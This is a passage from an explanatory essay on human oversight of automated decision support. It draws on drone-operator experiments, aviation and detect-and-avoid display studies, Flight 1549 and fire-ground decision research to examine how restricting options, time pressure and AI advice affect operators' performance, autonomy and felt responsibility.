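Rating one's control over a chord or an arrow is very different from judging one's responsibility for a crash. *Don't blame me*, a workshop paper by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), reports how responsible people felt after losing a simulated delivery drone. It uses data from the drone experiment described earlier, in which an AI limited the actions that some participants could select. A 2024 paper covers the same experiment's findings on autonomy, motivation and performance.

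The researchers have since written another version, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), for a peer-reviewed conference. Its abstract gives the same design and number of participants (274), so all three papers almost certainly describe the same people. They count as one study, so their agreement is not a replication.

### Ten emergencies

In each trial, the participant watched a 40-second video from the drone's camera, shown next to readings such as altitude, battery level, wind speed and distance to the next obstacle. After 30 seconds, a sound warned of a critical situation and the display highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, six actions replaced the video: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, or land at a particular location. The participant then had up to seven seconds to select one or reject them all.

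In the practice trial, the drone was approaching trees and needed to fly higher. Other emergencies involved bad weather, a broken camera or propeller, or a low battery. In each of the nine scored trials, only one of the six actions would save the drone.

The four groups, with one, two, four or six selectable actions, had about 68 people each. An AI had supposedly classed the greyed-out actions as unsafe. The researchers simulated this AI and made it perfectly accurate, so the right action was always selectable in the scored trials.

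After each choice, participants answered three written questions about their reasoning and learned whether the drone had survived. After the first, fifth, ninth and tenth trials, they rated their autonomy, motivation, workload and how meaningful the task felt. They answered questions about responsibility only once, after the tenth trial, in which every action led to a crash.

### A break between one option and two

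The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all participants on a measure and checks whether the ranks differ between groups. The test statistic, H, also gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in ranks associated with a person's group. With four groups and 274 people, that estimate is (H − 3) ÷ 270. For felt responsibility, H was 98.87, so the estimated share is about 36 percent.

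| Measure | Result with one selectable action | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the nine scored trials | Higher than in every other group | 47% |
| Felt responsibility for the last crash | Lower than in every other group | 36% |
| Perceived causality | Lower | 21% |
| Perceived autonomy | Lower than in every other group | 13% |
| Workload | Lower than with four or six actions | 10% |
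| Decision time | Shorter than in every other group | 10% |
| Knowledge of why the drone crashed | Lower | 6% |
| Meaningfulness of the task | Lower than with two or six actions | 5% |

Motivation did not differ between the groups.

The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt for the crash, in accuracy or in decision time. In the key-press experiments, by contrast, ratings of control rose with each added key.

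The three groups may still have differed a little. With about 68 people in each group and a correction for six comparisons, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. It could easily have missed a modest rise in felt responsibility from two actions to six.

The 2024 paper also includes a statistical model of how the ratings changed over time. Adding up the model's coefficients gives these averages for perceived autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 7.

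| Selectable actions | After trial 1 | After trial 5 | After trial 9 | After trial 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 4.36 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.79 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.79 |

The single-action group did not feel significantly less autonomous than the others after one trial, but it did by the fifth. Its sense that the task was meaningful fell from 4.96 to 4.53, while the other groups' ratings rose slightly. These changes appeared within about ten minutes of using the system. The effect might grow over months of work, or operators might get used to having one button.

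The break between one action and two is less clear in the last column. After the final crash, participants with two actions rated their autonomy about halfway between those with one and those with four. The gap between two and four could be due to chance, but participants also rated their responsibility at this point, so the gap is a reason not to treat two actions as a firm threshold.

Participants in every group decided quickly. In the ninth trial, they took about 2.9 seconds when they had one action available and about 3.5 to 3.6 seconds when they had more, so removing the choice saved roughly two-thirds of a second.

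### Why removing options did not improve accuracy

One might expect people with two selectable actions to save many more drones than people with six, since a random guess would be right half the time instead of one time in six. The 2024 paper's models imply roughly these success rates:

| Selectable actions | Random guessing | Trial 1 | Trial 5 | Trial 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
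| Four | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| Six | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

In the first trial, people with six actions did significantly worse than people with two. By the ninth, the gap had closed.

A likely explanation is that the AI removed actions nobody wanted. Faas and colleagues note that it always greyed out the most unsuitable ones. For example, someone watching a drone fly towards trees can already rule out flying lower. If participants learned to dismiss such actions quickly, people with six buttons may have weighed the same two or three actions as everyone else, and the remaining errors would have come from choosing the wrong one of those.

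This would also explain why felt responsibility was so similar with two, four and six actions. The groups had different numbers of buttons to press, but they may have seriously considered about the same number of actions. The result therefore gives little support for removing options that an operator might have good reason to choose.

Among participants who had a choice, performance was about five percentage points higher for each additional point on the scale of perceived autonomy. Feeling autonomous may help people perform, but success could equally have made them feel more autonomous, because they rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone.

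### Alerts the experiment did not include

The AI restricted participants' choices and gave no advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about alerts an operator can refuse. A test of directive guidance would have left all six actions available and highlighted one.

Other research suggests that the restriction mattered more than whether an AI imposed it. *A functional analysis of personal autonomy* (2022) describes experiments in which people experienced less agency when a human or an AI restricted what they decided, when they decided it or how. It made a negligible difference which of the two imposed the restriction.

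No group could choose between two workable actions, which is the kind of choice that advocates of offering several options want operators to have. In the scored trials, people with two actions had one that worked and one that crashed the drone, so they had to find the right answer and could not choose by preference.

The AI was always right, which also favoured restriction. With only one selectable action, people can't do better than the AI, so if it is right in 80 percent of emergencies, they save at most 80 percent of the drones. Participants with all six actions saved about 61 percent by the ninth trial. On these figures, restriction would help if the AI were right 80 percent of the time but do harm if it were right half the time. Trained operators would presumably save more than 61 percent of the drones unaided, so they would need a more accurate AI before restriction helped them.

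An algorithm's errors can worsen people's decisions even when they are free to disagree with it. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a patient-monitoring study by Dane Morey and colleagues in which accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the algorithm was most wrong, their decisions became more than 100 percent worse, even though they also had data that did not support its prediction. A drone overseer with one active button could not correct such an error even after noticing it.

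The participants were volunteers from an online recruitment site, probably with little experience of flying drones, and nothing real was at stake. They also faced ten emergencies in a row, whereas a professional overseer might wait weeks for one. The 2024 paper suggests that trained drone pilots might mind losing their autonomy more than people whose job has always been to supervise. This is a guess, but a reason to repeat the experiment with both groups.

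### Responsibility for a crash nobody could prevent

Faas and colleagues measured how responsible participants felt by asking how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." This crash was the tenth, so a participant with six buttons had no more power to prevent it than a participant with one.

The low ratings in the single-action group may therefore have been accurate. These participants pressed the only button they had, the drone crashed, and they concluded that the crash was largely not their doing. The ratings are not evidence that an operator has stopped taking the job seriously, since they are equally consistent with an operator who took it seriously and understood how little influence they had.

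People with more buttons, by contrast, had reason to think another action would have worked. In every earlier trial, one of their actions had worked, and some of the actions in the last trial looked plausible. Someone who flew left and crashed could reasonably suppose that flying higher would have avoided the crash. This belief was false, but nothing they had seen in the experiment contradicted it.

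The results on causality fit this explanation. The researchers combined three statements, one about having caused the crash and two about having been able to avoid or prevent it. Unsurprisingly, people with a single button agreed less with the last two. The knowledge questions covered whether participants could have foreseen the crash and whether they understood it. Faas and colleagues connect both results to the common philosophical view that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough. The ratings suggest that ordinary people apply something like these conditions to themselves.

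Participants' earlier results could also explain the difference. Before the tenth trial, people with one action had saved nearly every drone, while most people in the other groups had probably lost several through their own mistakes. Someone who had just crashed three or four drones might well assume that the latest crash was their fault too. Because the groups with two, four and six actions had similar success rates, that assumption would produce the same gap between the one-action group and the others, even if the number of buttons had no direct effect on felt responsibility.

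Researchers could separate these explanations by giving every group the same record of successes and failures before the final crash. They could also make that crash preventable, for example by having the AI highlight a wrong action while leaving the right one selectable. Participants could then rate their responsibility for an error they could have caught.

The 2024 paper listed the responsibility question among its exploratory measures, so the result calls for some caution. The difference between one action and several is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain.

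### Inconsistencies in the responsibility paper

If people with one button felt less responsible, they may have shifted responsibility to the AI, as Cummings's idea of a moral buffer predicts. The 2026 paper is inconsistent on whether this happened. Faas and colleagues write in the abstract that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but in the results they report a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), which came from the groups with one action and six actions.

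The paper describes the ratings as having "varied more" with one action. This could mean they were more spread out, but the test used is designed to detect higher or lower ratings, and the paper does not state a direction. Either way, the difference was small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation, compared with 36 percent for participants' own responsibility. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly. Most of the responsibility that the single-action group declined does not seem to have gone to either of them.

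This is possible because the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could hold everyone responsible or no one. They might also have blamed the company that operated the drone, or bad luck, but the researchers did not ask about these.

Faas and colleagues conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because every group held it responsible to a similar degree. The question does not support that conclusion, because its statement, "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", could mean only that the system caused the crash. A driver can say that worn brakes were responsible for an accident without considering them a moral agent. The questionnaire also included questions about blame and punishment. The answers would be better evidence, but the 2026 paper does not report them.

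The counts of rejected actions do not match either. In the results, participants rejected all the actions 22 times when one was selectable, 11 times with two, 6 with four and 11 with six, a total of 50. The discussion gives the total as 44 out of 2,800 decisions. That many decisions would require all 280 recruited participants, but the analysis included only 274. The researchers may have counted rejections before excluding the other six.

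On either count, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The rate was about 3 percent in the single-action group and 1.3 percent in the other groups combined. The single-action group could disagree with the AI only by rejecting the action, so some of that group's 22 rejections may have been attempts to overrule the AI.

The paper also gives p = 0.01 for each comparison of felt responsibility between the single-action group and another group. With an overall H of nearly 99, these p-values should be far smaller, so the researchers may have meant "less than 0.01". None of these problems undermines the main finding, and the researchers have published their data, so others can check the figures.

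### Pseudo-choices

Operators felt similarly responsible whether they had two, four or six actions to choose from. Faas and colleagues therefore suggest that designers may remove ineffective actions without making operators feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice remains. They see this as promising for work in which errors are dangerous.

The researchers also see how a designer could abuse this effect. If a second button is enough to make people feel responsible, a company could add one that makes no practical difference, and its overseer would feel responsible for decisions the system had in effect already made. The researchers cite Sterz and others, who argue that oversight based on such pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible and should not satisfy the European Union's AI Act. The act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which gives companies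 a motive to keep a person in the role even if that person has little to decide.

Faas and colleagues believe their results support this position, since participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody had a meaningful choice in the last trial, because every selectable action crashed the drone. Participants with two, four or six buttons still felt more responsible for the result than those with one. The experiment thus gives stronger grounds for the warning than Faas and colleagues claim, because it shows that options that cannot work may be enough to make people feel responsible, provided they look as though they could work.

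The researchers' own standard also raises a question about the group with two actions. They write that if an AI left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would become ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the human morally responsible. In the scored trials, that group had one action that worked and one that did not. The wrong action may have looked plausible enough to make the choice a real test of judgement. Even so, the person could contribute only by avoiding the one remaining mistake, which the system could have prevented by greying out one more button.

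Accuracy improved only when the AI left operators no choice, so Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer when the safest design leaves that person with nothing to contribute. In their experiment, the answer depends on the AI being perfect. An overseer could contribute by catching a fallible AI's errors, but only if the design left the right action selectable and gave the overseer enough information to recognise it.

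How responsible operators feel is therefore a poor test of whether they have a real choice. Designers could instead check how often an operator's choice changes the outcome, and how often the operator could have known which action was better. Operators might eventually notice that their buttons make no difference, but in a job where emergencies are rare, that could take years. Participants in the drone experiment had nine trials with real consequences on the screen before the one that nobody could win.

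## How much deliberation the available time allows

An operator with several workable options has a real choice only if there is time to compare them. The time needed depends on what the operator must do with each option. Choosing among practised responses usually takes less than a second, but airline pilots took about half a minute to judge two unfamiliar proposals for handling a fault.

### The Hick-Hyman law

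In the early 1950s the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman measured how quickly people respond when any of several signals may appear. In a typical task, a person faces a row of lamps, each with its own key, and presses the matching key when a lamp lights up. Hick found that reaction time grows with the logarithm of the number of lamps:

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of equally likely signals, and *a* is the time needed to see a signal and move a finger. The last term is the time spent choosing, and *b* sets how fast it grows. The added 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp has lit yet, which the person also has to rule out.

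With one, three and seven options, log₂(*n* + 1) is 1, 2 and 3. If *b* is 0.15 seconds, a typical laboratory value, choosing takes 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds. Going from one option to seven therefore adds only 0.30 seconds. The increase is small because people behave as if they ruled out half of the remaining possibilities at each step, so doubling the possibilities adds only one step.

The formula assumes that every signal is equally likely. People who expect a particular signal can prepare for it, so Hyman replaced the number of options with a measure of uncertainty, the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all the options, where *p* is the probability of each. Three equally likely options give 1.58. If one option's probability is 80 percent and the others' are 10 percent each, the figure falls to 0.92 and the average response is faster. Practice also reduces *b*, which can fall close to zero after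 thousands of trials.

A pilot responding to a familiar call of "Climb" or "Descend" is in much the same position as a person in the lamp task, where the signal determines the right key and nobody has to judge whether one key is better than another. A pilot given a list of three manoeuvres has to read each one, picture where it would take the aircraft and compare the results, and this work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. TCAS II is designed on the assumption that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds. If each manoeuvre took four seconds to consider, three would take 12 seconds and seven would take 28.

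Even the drone experiment did not fit the formula. Adding a second action slowed participants several times as much as the formula predicts, and adding four more hardly slowed them further.

### Half a minute for two options

In the 2011 conference paper *Effective Naturalistic Decision Support for Dynamic Reconfiguration Onboard Modern Aircraft*, Montano, McDermid and Cairns timed 13 airline pilots in a simulated Boeing 737. After a fault, the aircraft could no longer run all its electronic functions. The display proposed two ways to reconfigure the system, each switching off a different critical function, and one proposal was wrong. The researchers asked the pilots to choose correctly and as fast as they could.

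| Information about the fault | Average decision time | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 37 seconds | 15 of 26 |
| Description and diagram | 35 seconds | 20 of 26 |
| Description, diagram, explanations and consequences | 29 seconds | 22 of 26 |

With only a short description, the pilots took longest to decide and did little better than chance. The fullest display gave them more to read, but they decided faster and switched between the proposals less often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because every pilot saw the three displays in the same order.

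The Hick-Hyman law predicts about a quarter of a second of choosing time for a practised choice between two keys. The pilots took more than a hundred times as long, presumably because they spent most of that time working out what had gone wrong and what each proposal would do.

A single recommendation can take just as long as a list if the pilot still has to work out whether it is right. In another experiment by Montano and colleagues, the display offered only one reconfiguration, which pilots could accept or reject in favour of a safe mode. All the pilots received a correct recommendation marked as fully reliable, then a wrong one marked as low reliability for one group and medium for the other. Averaged over both recommendations, decisions took 33 seconds in the low-reliability group and 42 seconds in the medium group.

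### How fire commanders decide

Experienced people often skip the comparison. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described at least one difficult incident from beginning to end. The researchers reconstructed the timeline and looked for points at which the officer could have acted differently. The officers had decided in under a minute at 78 percent of the 156 points they found.

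| How the officer decided | Decision points |
|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the usual action | 127 |
| Compared options | 18 |
| Devised an action for an unfamiliar situation | 11 |
| Chose from options that someone else supplied | 0 |

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, where groups made many of the decisions over several hours. Elsewhere in the report, the researchers count 16 comparisons, but either figure is about a tenth of the total.

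Klein and colleagues called the way fire officers usually decide "recognition-primed decision making". An officer notices cues such as the colour of the smoke and recognises the kind of fire, which brings to mind what to expect next and what officers normally do. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out that action. The officer orders it if it works in imagination, and otherwise adjusts it or moves on to the next action that comes to mind. Because officers consider one action at a time, they usually have something ready to do if time runs out.

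In one incident, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down from the supports of a sign. The officer in charge considered the standard harness and then a rescue strap, but rejected both because they attach from the front, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt the strap. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and ordered his crew to use it. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big for the woman, and she slipped through it and fell, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. Afterwards the officer realised that he should have used an ordinary rope, which he had never considered.

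Advocates of directive guidance can point out that experts under pressure rarely compare options, so a list of options may make them do something they normally avoid. Advocates of continuous support can reply that the one option experts consider is their own, and that a computer's instruction replaces it without giving them the understanding behind it. The overpass rescue is some evidence in favor of lists, since a list of equipment might have reminded the officer of the rope.

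Probably nobody offered the officers a list, so the zero in the table does not show that experts would reject one. The study also relied on people's memories, and the researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way. However, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparisons before considering other explanations, so they probably missed few.

The officers said they had not felt they were making decisions. Their answers to a questionnaire about freedom of choice might therefore suggest that they had little ownership of their actions, even though those actions drew on decades of their own experience.

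### What 35 seconds cost Flight 1549

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of geese after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. The Airbus A320 lost almost all thrust from both engines at roughly 3,000 feet. About three and a half minutes later the captain landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, used simulators to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. The pilots in the simulators knew in advance exactly what would happen.

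| Runway | When the pilot turned towards it | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | Immediately | 5 of 7 |
| LaGuardia 22 | Immediately | 2 of 6 |
| Teterboro 19 | Immediately | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 0 of 1 |

The investigators added the 35-second delay to represent the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust it had lost and decide what to do. They concluded that landing on the river had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

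One failed run is weak evidence by itself, since two of the seven immediate attempts at the same runway also failed. The A320's glide performance is stronger evidence. According to the airline's checklist, the aircraft loses about 1,600 feet per minute in a glide and can travel up to 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet. In 35 seconds it would lose about 930 feet, or up to 2.3 miles of range, and it might be flying away from the airport during that time. This is a rough estimate, because the aircraft at first kept climbing as it lost speed. But it was already 4.5 miles from the nearer LaGuardia runway when it struck the birds, so losing that much range would matter a great deal.

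An alert that immediately instructed the crew to return to runway 13 could have saved those seconds. It would also have committed them to a glide across Manhattan that fully briefed pilots failed to complete in two of seven attempts. The captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice". Deliberating lost the crew height, but it also let them establish that they could not safely reach the airport.

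A descriptive alert could have saved the crew time without making the decision for them. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too damaged to recover. The NTSB concluded that the crew would not have attempted the restart if the engine computers had been able to indicate that thrust could not be restored. Meanwhile, the captain was flying and looking for a place to land, so the information might not have led to an earlier turn, but it would have freed the first officer to prepare for landing on water.

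### Time pressure and advice from AI

When a deadline leaves no time to check advice, people may rely on it more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test of this in pathology, with 28 participants. Its measure of reliance is based on how far people move from their own estimate towards the AI's. In a basic version of this measure, someone who estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent scores 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

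That increase is modest. On the basic version of the measure, it would move an answer by just over one percentage point if the person and the AI were 20 points apart. Relying more on the AI does not necessarily mean making more mistakes, because its advice may be right. The finding about confidence is more relevant to decision ownership. Participants who were more confident while using the AI also tended to rely on it more, so feeling sure of an answer is poor evidence that someone worked it out independently.

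Earlier experiments have had mixed results. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes one in which people with more time were more likely to replace their first decision with the AI's. In another, people under time pressure responded fastest if they saw the AI's recommendation before making any decision, and they were about as accurate as people given other kinds of support.

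Whether operators see the recommendation before or after deciding may explain some of the disagreement. Showing it first saves time because the operator can accept it straight away, without having to reconsider a decision already made. But the operator then starts from the system's answer, which advocates of continuous support want to avoid.

Giving people more time does not reliably improve their use of advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but worse at accepting its help when it was right. With higher stakes, this pattern tended to shift towards following the AI even when it was wrong. The participants chose how long to take and may have spent more time on the cases they found hardest, so extra time may not have caused either effect.

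### Triage with an artificial agent

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, observed seven health professionals as they worked with an artificial agent in a simulated pandemic. They had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited. The participants worked with three versions of the agent, always in the same order:

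- **Advice.** The agent recommended care for each patient, and the professional decided.
- **Shared work.** The agent decided routine cases and passed morally difficult ones to the professional, who could change this division.
- **Autonomy.** The agent decided every case according to priorities the professional had set beforehand, and the professional could only watch.

All three versions explained the agent's reasoning, but the professionals rarely used the explanations. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards they all said the explanations were useful, but an explanation cannot improve a decision if the operator has no time to read it.

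Most of the professionals preferred the advice version. They felt in control and strongly responsible for the patients. But when the agent disagreed with them, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". Van der Waa and colleagues had based the advice on the choices of ten people who were not medical experts.

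The study had seven participants, too few to establish how common this is, but it shows that a person can feel responsible for a decision while deferring to advice whose source they have misunderstood.

### Owning an action without deliberating

Operators may own their response to an instruction even if they have no time to weigh it. Everyday cases suggest that a person can own an act without deliberating at the moment of acting. A driver who brakes when a child runs into the road doesn't compare braking with swerving, but the braking is still the driver's own act.

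Defenders of TCAS II rely on this point when they reply that pilots made the decision in training. In steps, the argument is:

1. People can decide in advance what they will do if a certain situation arises.
2. In training, a pilot learns what an alert requires, why the rule exists and when to refuse it, and accepts the rule on that basis.
3. When the alert sounds in a situation of that kind, the pilot carries out the earlier decision.
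4. The act is therefore the pilot's own, even if there was no time to think about it again.

People reason in the same way about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to judge well at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

A briefing can bring the earlier decision much closer in time to the act. Before take-off, airline crews commonly review their plan for an engine failure, which is to stop below a certain speed and continue above it. They commit to this plan minutes beforehand, for that runway and that day's weather. If an engine then fails, the captain can act at once on a decision the crew has just made.

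The argument depends heavily on what "accepts" means. A pilot who clicked through a training module to keep a job has only agreed to obey, so under this argument that pilot has a much weaker claim to own the later decision to climb.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have proposed a similar idea for autonomous systems. As van der Waa and colleagues summarize it, a system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one person who designed it or interacts with it. That person could be an engineer, so a system can meet this requirement even if the operator doesn't own the decision.

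The triage study roughly indicates whether people feel ownership of decisions through their earlier choices. Before using the shared and autonomous versions, the professionals answered four questions about whether to prioritise patients by age, profession, gender and family situation. The agent scored the severity of each patient's symptoms as 1, 2 or 3, then added 0.25 for each priority the patient met and subtracted 0.25 for each one they did not. Patients who scored at least 2.5 went to intensive care if a bed was free. For example, if a professional had prioritised people under 60 and parents, a 40-year-old parent with average symptoms would score 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and go to intensive care. A childless 70-year-old with the same symptoms would score 1.5 and go to the ward.

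The professionals' answers could therefore decide who received an intensive care bed. But none of them felt that setting priorities had given them control, and they felt least responsible when the agent acted alone. The argument is about whose decision it was, not how it felt, so this result does not refute it. Answering four questions is also a much smaller commitment than pilot training, and the professionals could not stop the autonomous agent, whereas a pilot who follows "Climb" by hand still moves the controls and can refuse. Still, the result suggests that designers should not expect a settings page to make operators feel that later decisions are theirs.

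### A failure outside the training

An earlier commitment covers only the situations people had in mind when they made it, and Flight 1549 was not one of them. The airline's training for a double engine failure started at 25,000 feet and always ended with crews restarting an engine, so pilots never had to practise a forced landing with both engines dead. The Flight 1549 crew completed only about a third of the checklist, which Airbus had written for failures above 20,000 feet, and never reached the part about landing on water.

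The river landing was clearly the captain's own decision. He considered LaGuardia, Teterboro and the river, and rejected the two airports because he judged that he could not reach them safely. No procedure he had accepted told him to land on the river, so his ownership of the decision cannot have come entirely from accepting a procedure.

Even so, the captain said his training had "absolutely" helped, because he had learned to keep control of the aircraft, manage the situation and land as soon as circumstances allowed. Those priorities applied at any height, but he had to work out for himself where to land. He also started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, immediately after the engines failed. The crew never reached this step in the checklist. The NTSB found that starting the unit early preserved electrical power and the flight controls' protection against a stall,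 and that the crew would not have started it if they had simply followed the checklist in order.

The argument from earlier commitment therefore works for a familiar emergency, but in an unfamiliar one the operator has to contribute something at the time. The operator must also notice that the emergency is unfamiliar. One of Klein's firefighters led his crew into a burning house, where they sprayed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". The researchers' explanation was that the combination of heat, quiet and the water's weak effect did not match the fires he knew.

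Designers can build some of this recognition into a procedure. The NTSB wanted guidelines on checklist design to consider "gates", which send a crew to a different step when a condition applies, such as being below 3,000 feet. An alert could also show the conditions under which its instruction is valid. But someone has to think of each condition in advance, and nobody at Airbus had considered writing a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

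## What aviation display studies found about speed and errors

A remote pilot cannot look out of the aircraft for other traffic, so an uncrewed aircraft needs a detect-and-avoid system. This system tracks nearby aircraft and warns the pilot early enough to keep a comfortable distance, well before a last-resort system like TCAS II would act. Researchers have tested several detect-and-avoid displays in simulators and recorded how pilots responded to different forms of guidance.

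### Directive guidance and the pilot's own manoeuvres

In *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*, Rorie and Fern (2015) had nine pilots fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft through civil airspace with four displays that gave different amounts of guidance. The pilots took the least time to carry out a manoeuvre when they had directive guidance, but they preferred a tool that let them try out a manoeuvre of their own and see how safe it would be.

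Directive guidance was fast both because it was clear and because pilots had less to enter. Monk and Roberts, in *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*, explain that the system had already loaded the recommended manoeuvre into the controls, so the pilot only had to send it to the aircraft. The time saved therefore includes time pilots would otherwise have spent entering a heading or altitude. A fairer test would also load manoeuvres that pilots chose themselves, as soon as they had picked them.

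### Bands of safe and unsafe headings

*Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) tested four displays that left the choice of manoeuvre to the pilot and loaded nothing into the controls. Sixteen active-duty American military pilots, averaging 1,100 hours on uncrewed aircraft, flew one mission with each display. They met six to eight other aircraft per mission and usually had to agree a manoeuvre with an air traffic controller before making it.

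The pilots' task was to stay "well clear" of the other aircraft. They failed if another aircraft was within 450 feet vertically, was on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, and was less than 35 seconds from coming that close. The researchers estimated the time as

*τ* = (*r*² − *D*²) ÷ (*r* × *v*)

where *r* is the distance between the aircraft, *v* is their closing speed and *D* is 4,000 feet. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart (18,228 feet) and closing at 300 knots (506 feet per second) have about 34 seconds, so they would already count as too close. Losing well clear is therefore an early failure and seldom a near-collision. Only 30 percent of the losses brought the aircraft within both 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, and none became a near mid-air collision.

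The first alert that called for action normally appeared up to 75 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, so these pilots had far longer to respond than a TCAS II resolution advisory allows.

| Display | Guidance on manoeuvres | Encounters in which pilots lost well clear | Ease of use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | None | Just under 20% | 3.88 |
| Vector planner | An arrow the pilot could turn to test one heading at a time, with a similar tool for altitudes | About 10% | 2.88 |
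| Stratway+ | Yellow bands over unsafe headings and altitudes | 6% | 4.13 |
| Omni Bands | Bands coloured by how serious the predicted alert would be | 4% | 4.75 |

The ease-of-use ratings come from Monk and Roberts, who surveyed the same 16 pilots. The losses exclude cases the researchers judged outside the pilot's control, such as when the other aircraft turned at the last moment.

Both band displays had significantly fewer losses than the information-only display (p = 0.016 for Stratway+ and p = 0.001 for Omni Bands), but neither differed significantly from the vector planner at the 0.05 level (p = 0.56 and p = 0.09). The abstract's claim that the band displays had significantly fewer losses than the displays without bands therefore goes further than the results. After a standard correction for six comparisons, only the difference between Omni Bands and the information-only display would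 remain significant.

That difference matters for alert design because the information-only display is a purely descriptive alert. It showed where the other aircraft was and warned of trouble, but the pilot had to work out which headings were safe. Even with 70 to 80 seconds of warning, pilots with this display lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays combined. Some chose a turn that was too small or in the wrong direction, and others avoided the aircraft but then turned back towards their route too soon. The bands helped with both problems by showing which headings were still unsafe.

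Pilots also responded faster with the bands than with either of the other displays. In this comparison, they did not have to give up their choice of manoeuvre to gain speed or safety.

The vector planner resembles the tool that Rorie and Fern's pilots liked best, yet half the pilots in the 2016 study ranked it last, and 14 of the 16 ranked Omni Bands first. The later version took more work because pilots had to drag the arrow to each heading they wanted to test, the result stayed on the screen for only five seconds, and they then had to enter the manoeuvre separately. Mueller and colleagues report that using it took, on average, no more than three to five seconds longer than using the bands. Pilots may well like testing their own ideas, but they seem to like it much less when it takes several extra steps.

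### Bands against a single advised route

Ten years later, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, compared bands directly with a single recommendation. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of two drones on a collision course. The display showed ACAS Xu heading bands in one set of videos. In the other set, it drew a route around the other drone and marked the heading to fly in green.

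Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route, and the ninth had no preference. They rated the route system more competent (p = 0.011), more trustworthy (p = 0.033) and less risky, though the difference in risk was only just significant (p = 0.049).

But the videos made the bands look worse than necessary. The researchers had simulated a pilot who always turned towards the nearest edge of the band and turned back as soon as the band moved. The drone therefore weaved left and right, and in one of the two encounters it flew alongside the other drone without getting past. With the advised route, it turned right early and passed behind the other drone. Several participants said they would have turned right with the bands too, going through the unsafe headings to the far side. The bands allowed that turn, but the simulated pilot didn't make it, and the participants could only watch.

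The route system also had more information. It used the planned routes of both drones, whereas the bands used only the drones' current positions and speeds. It gave its advice at least 160 seconds before the collision, compared with about 100 seconds for the bands. A band display could also use planned routes, and Omni Bands already used the pilot's own flight plan. Participants may have preferred the route system because it solved the problem better, regardless of how it presented its guidance.

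The participants did not fly, so the study has no response times or losses of separation for them. Stroeve and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to ACAS Xu's guidance, including time spent talking to a controller. They give no comparable figure for the route display.

One participant suggested drawing the advised route on top of the bands. A pilot could then follow the advice at once and still see which other headings would work. This might preserve more of the pilot's judgement than showing the route alone, although the highlighted route could draw attention away from the alternatives.

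### Changing the form of guidance as time runs out

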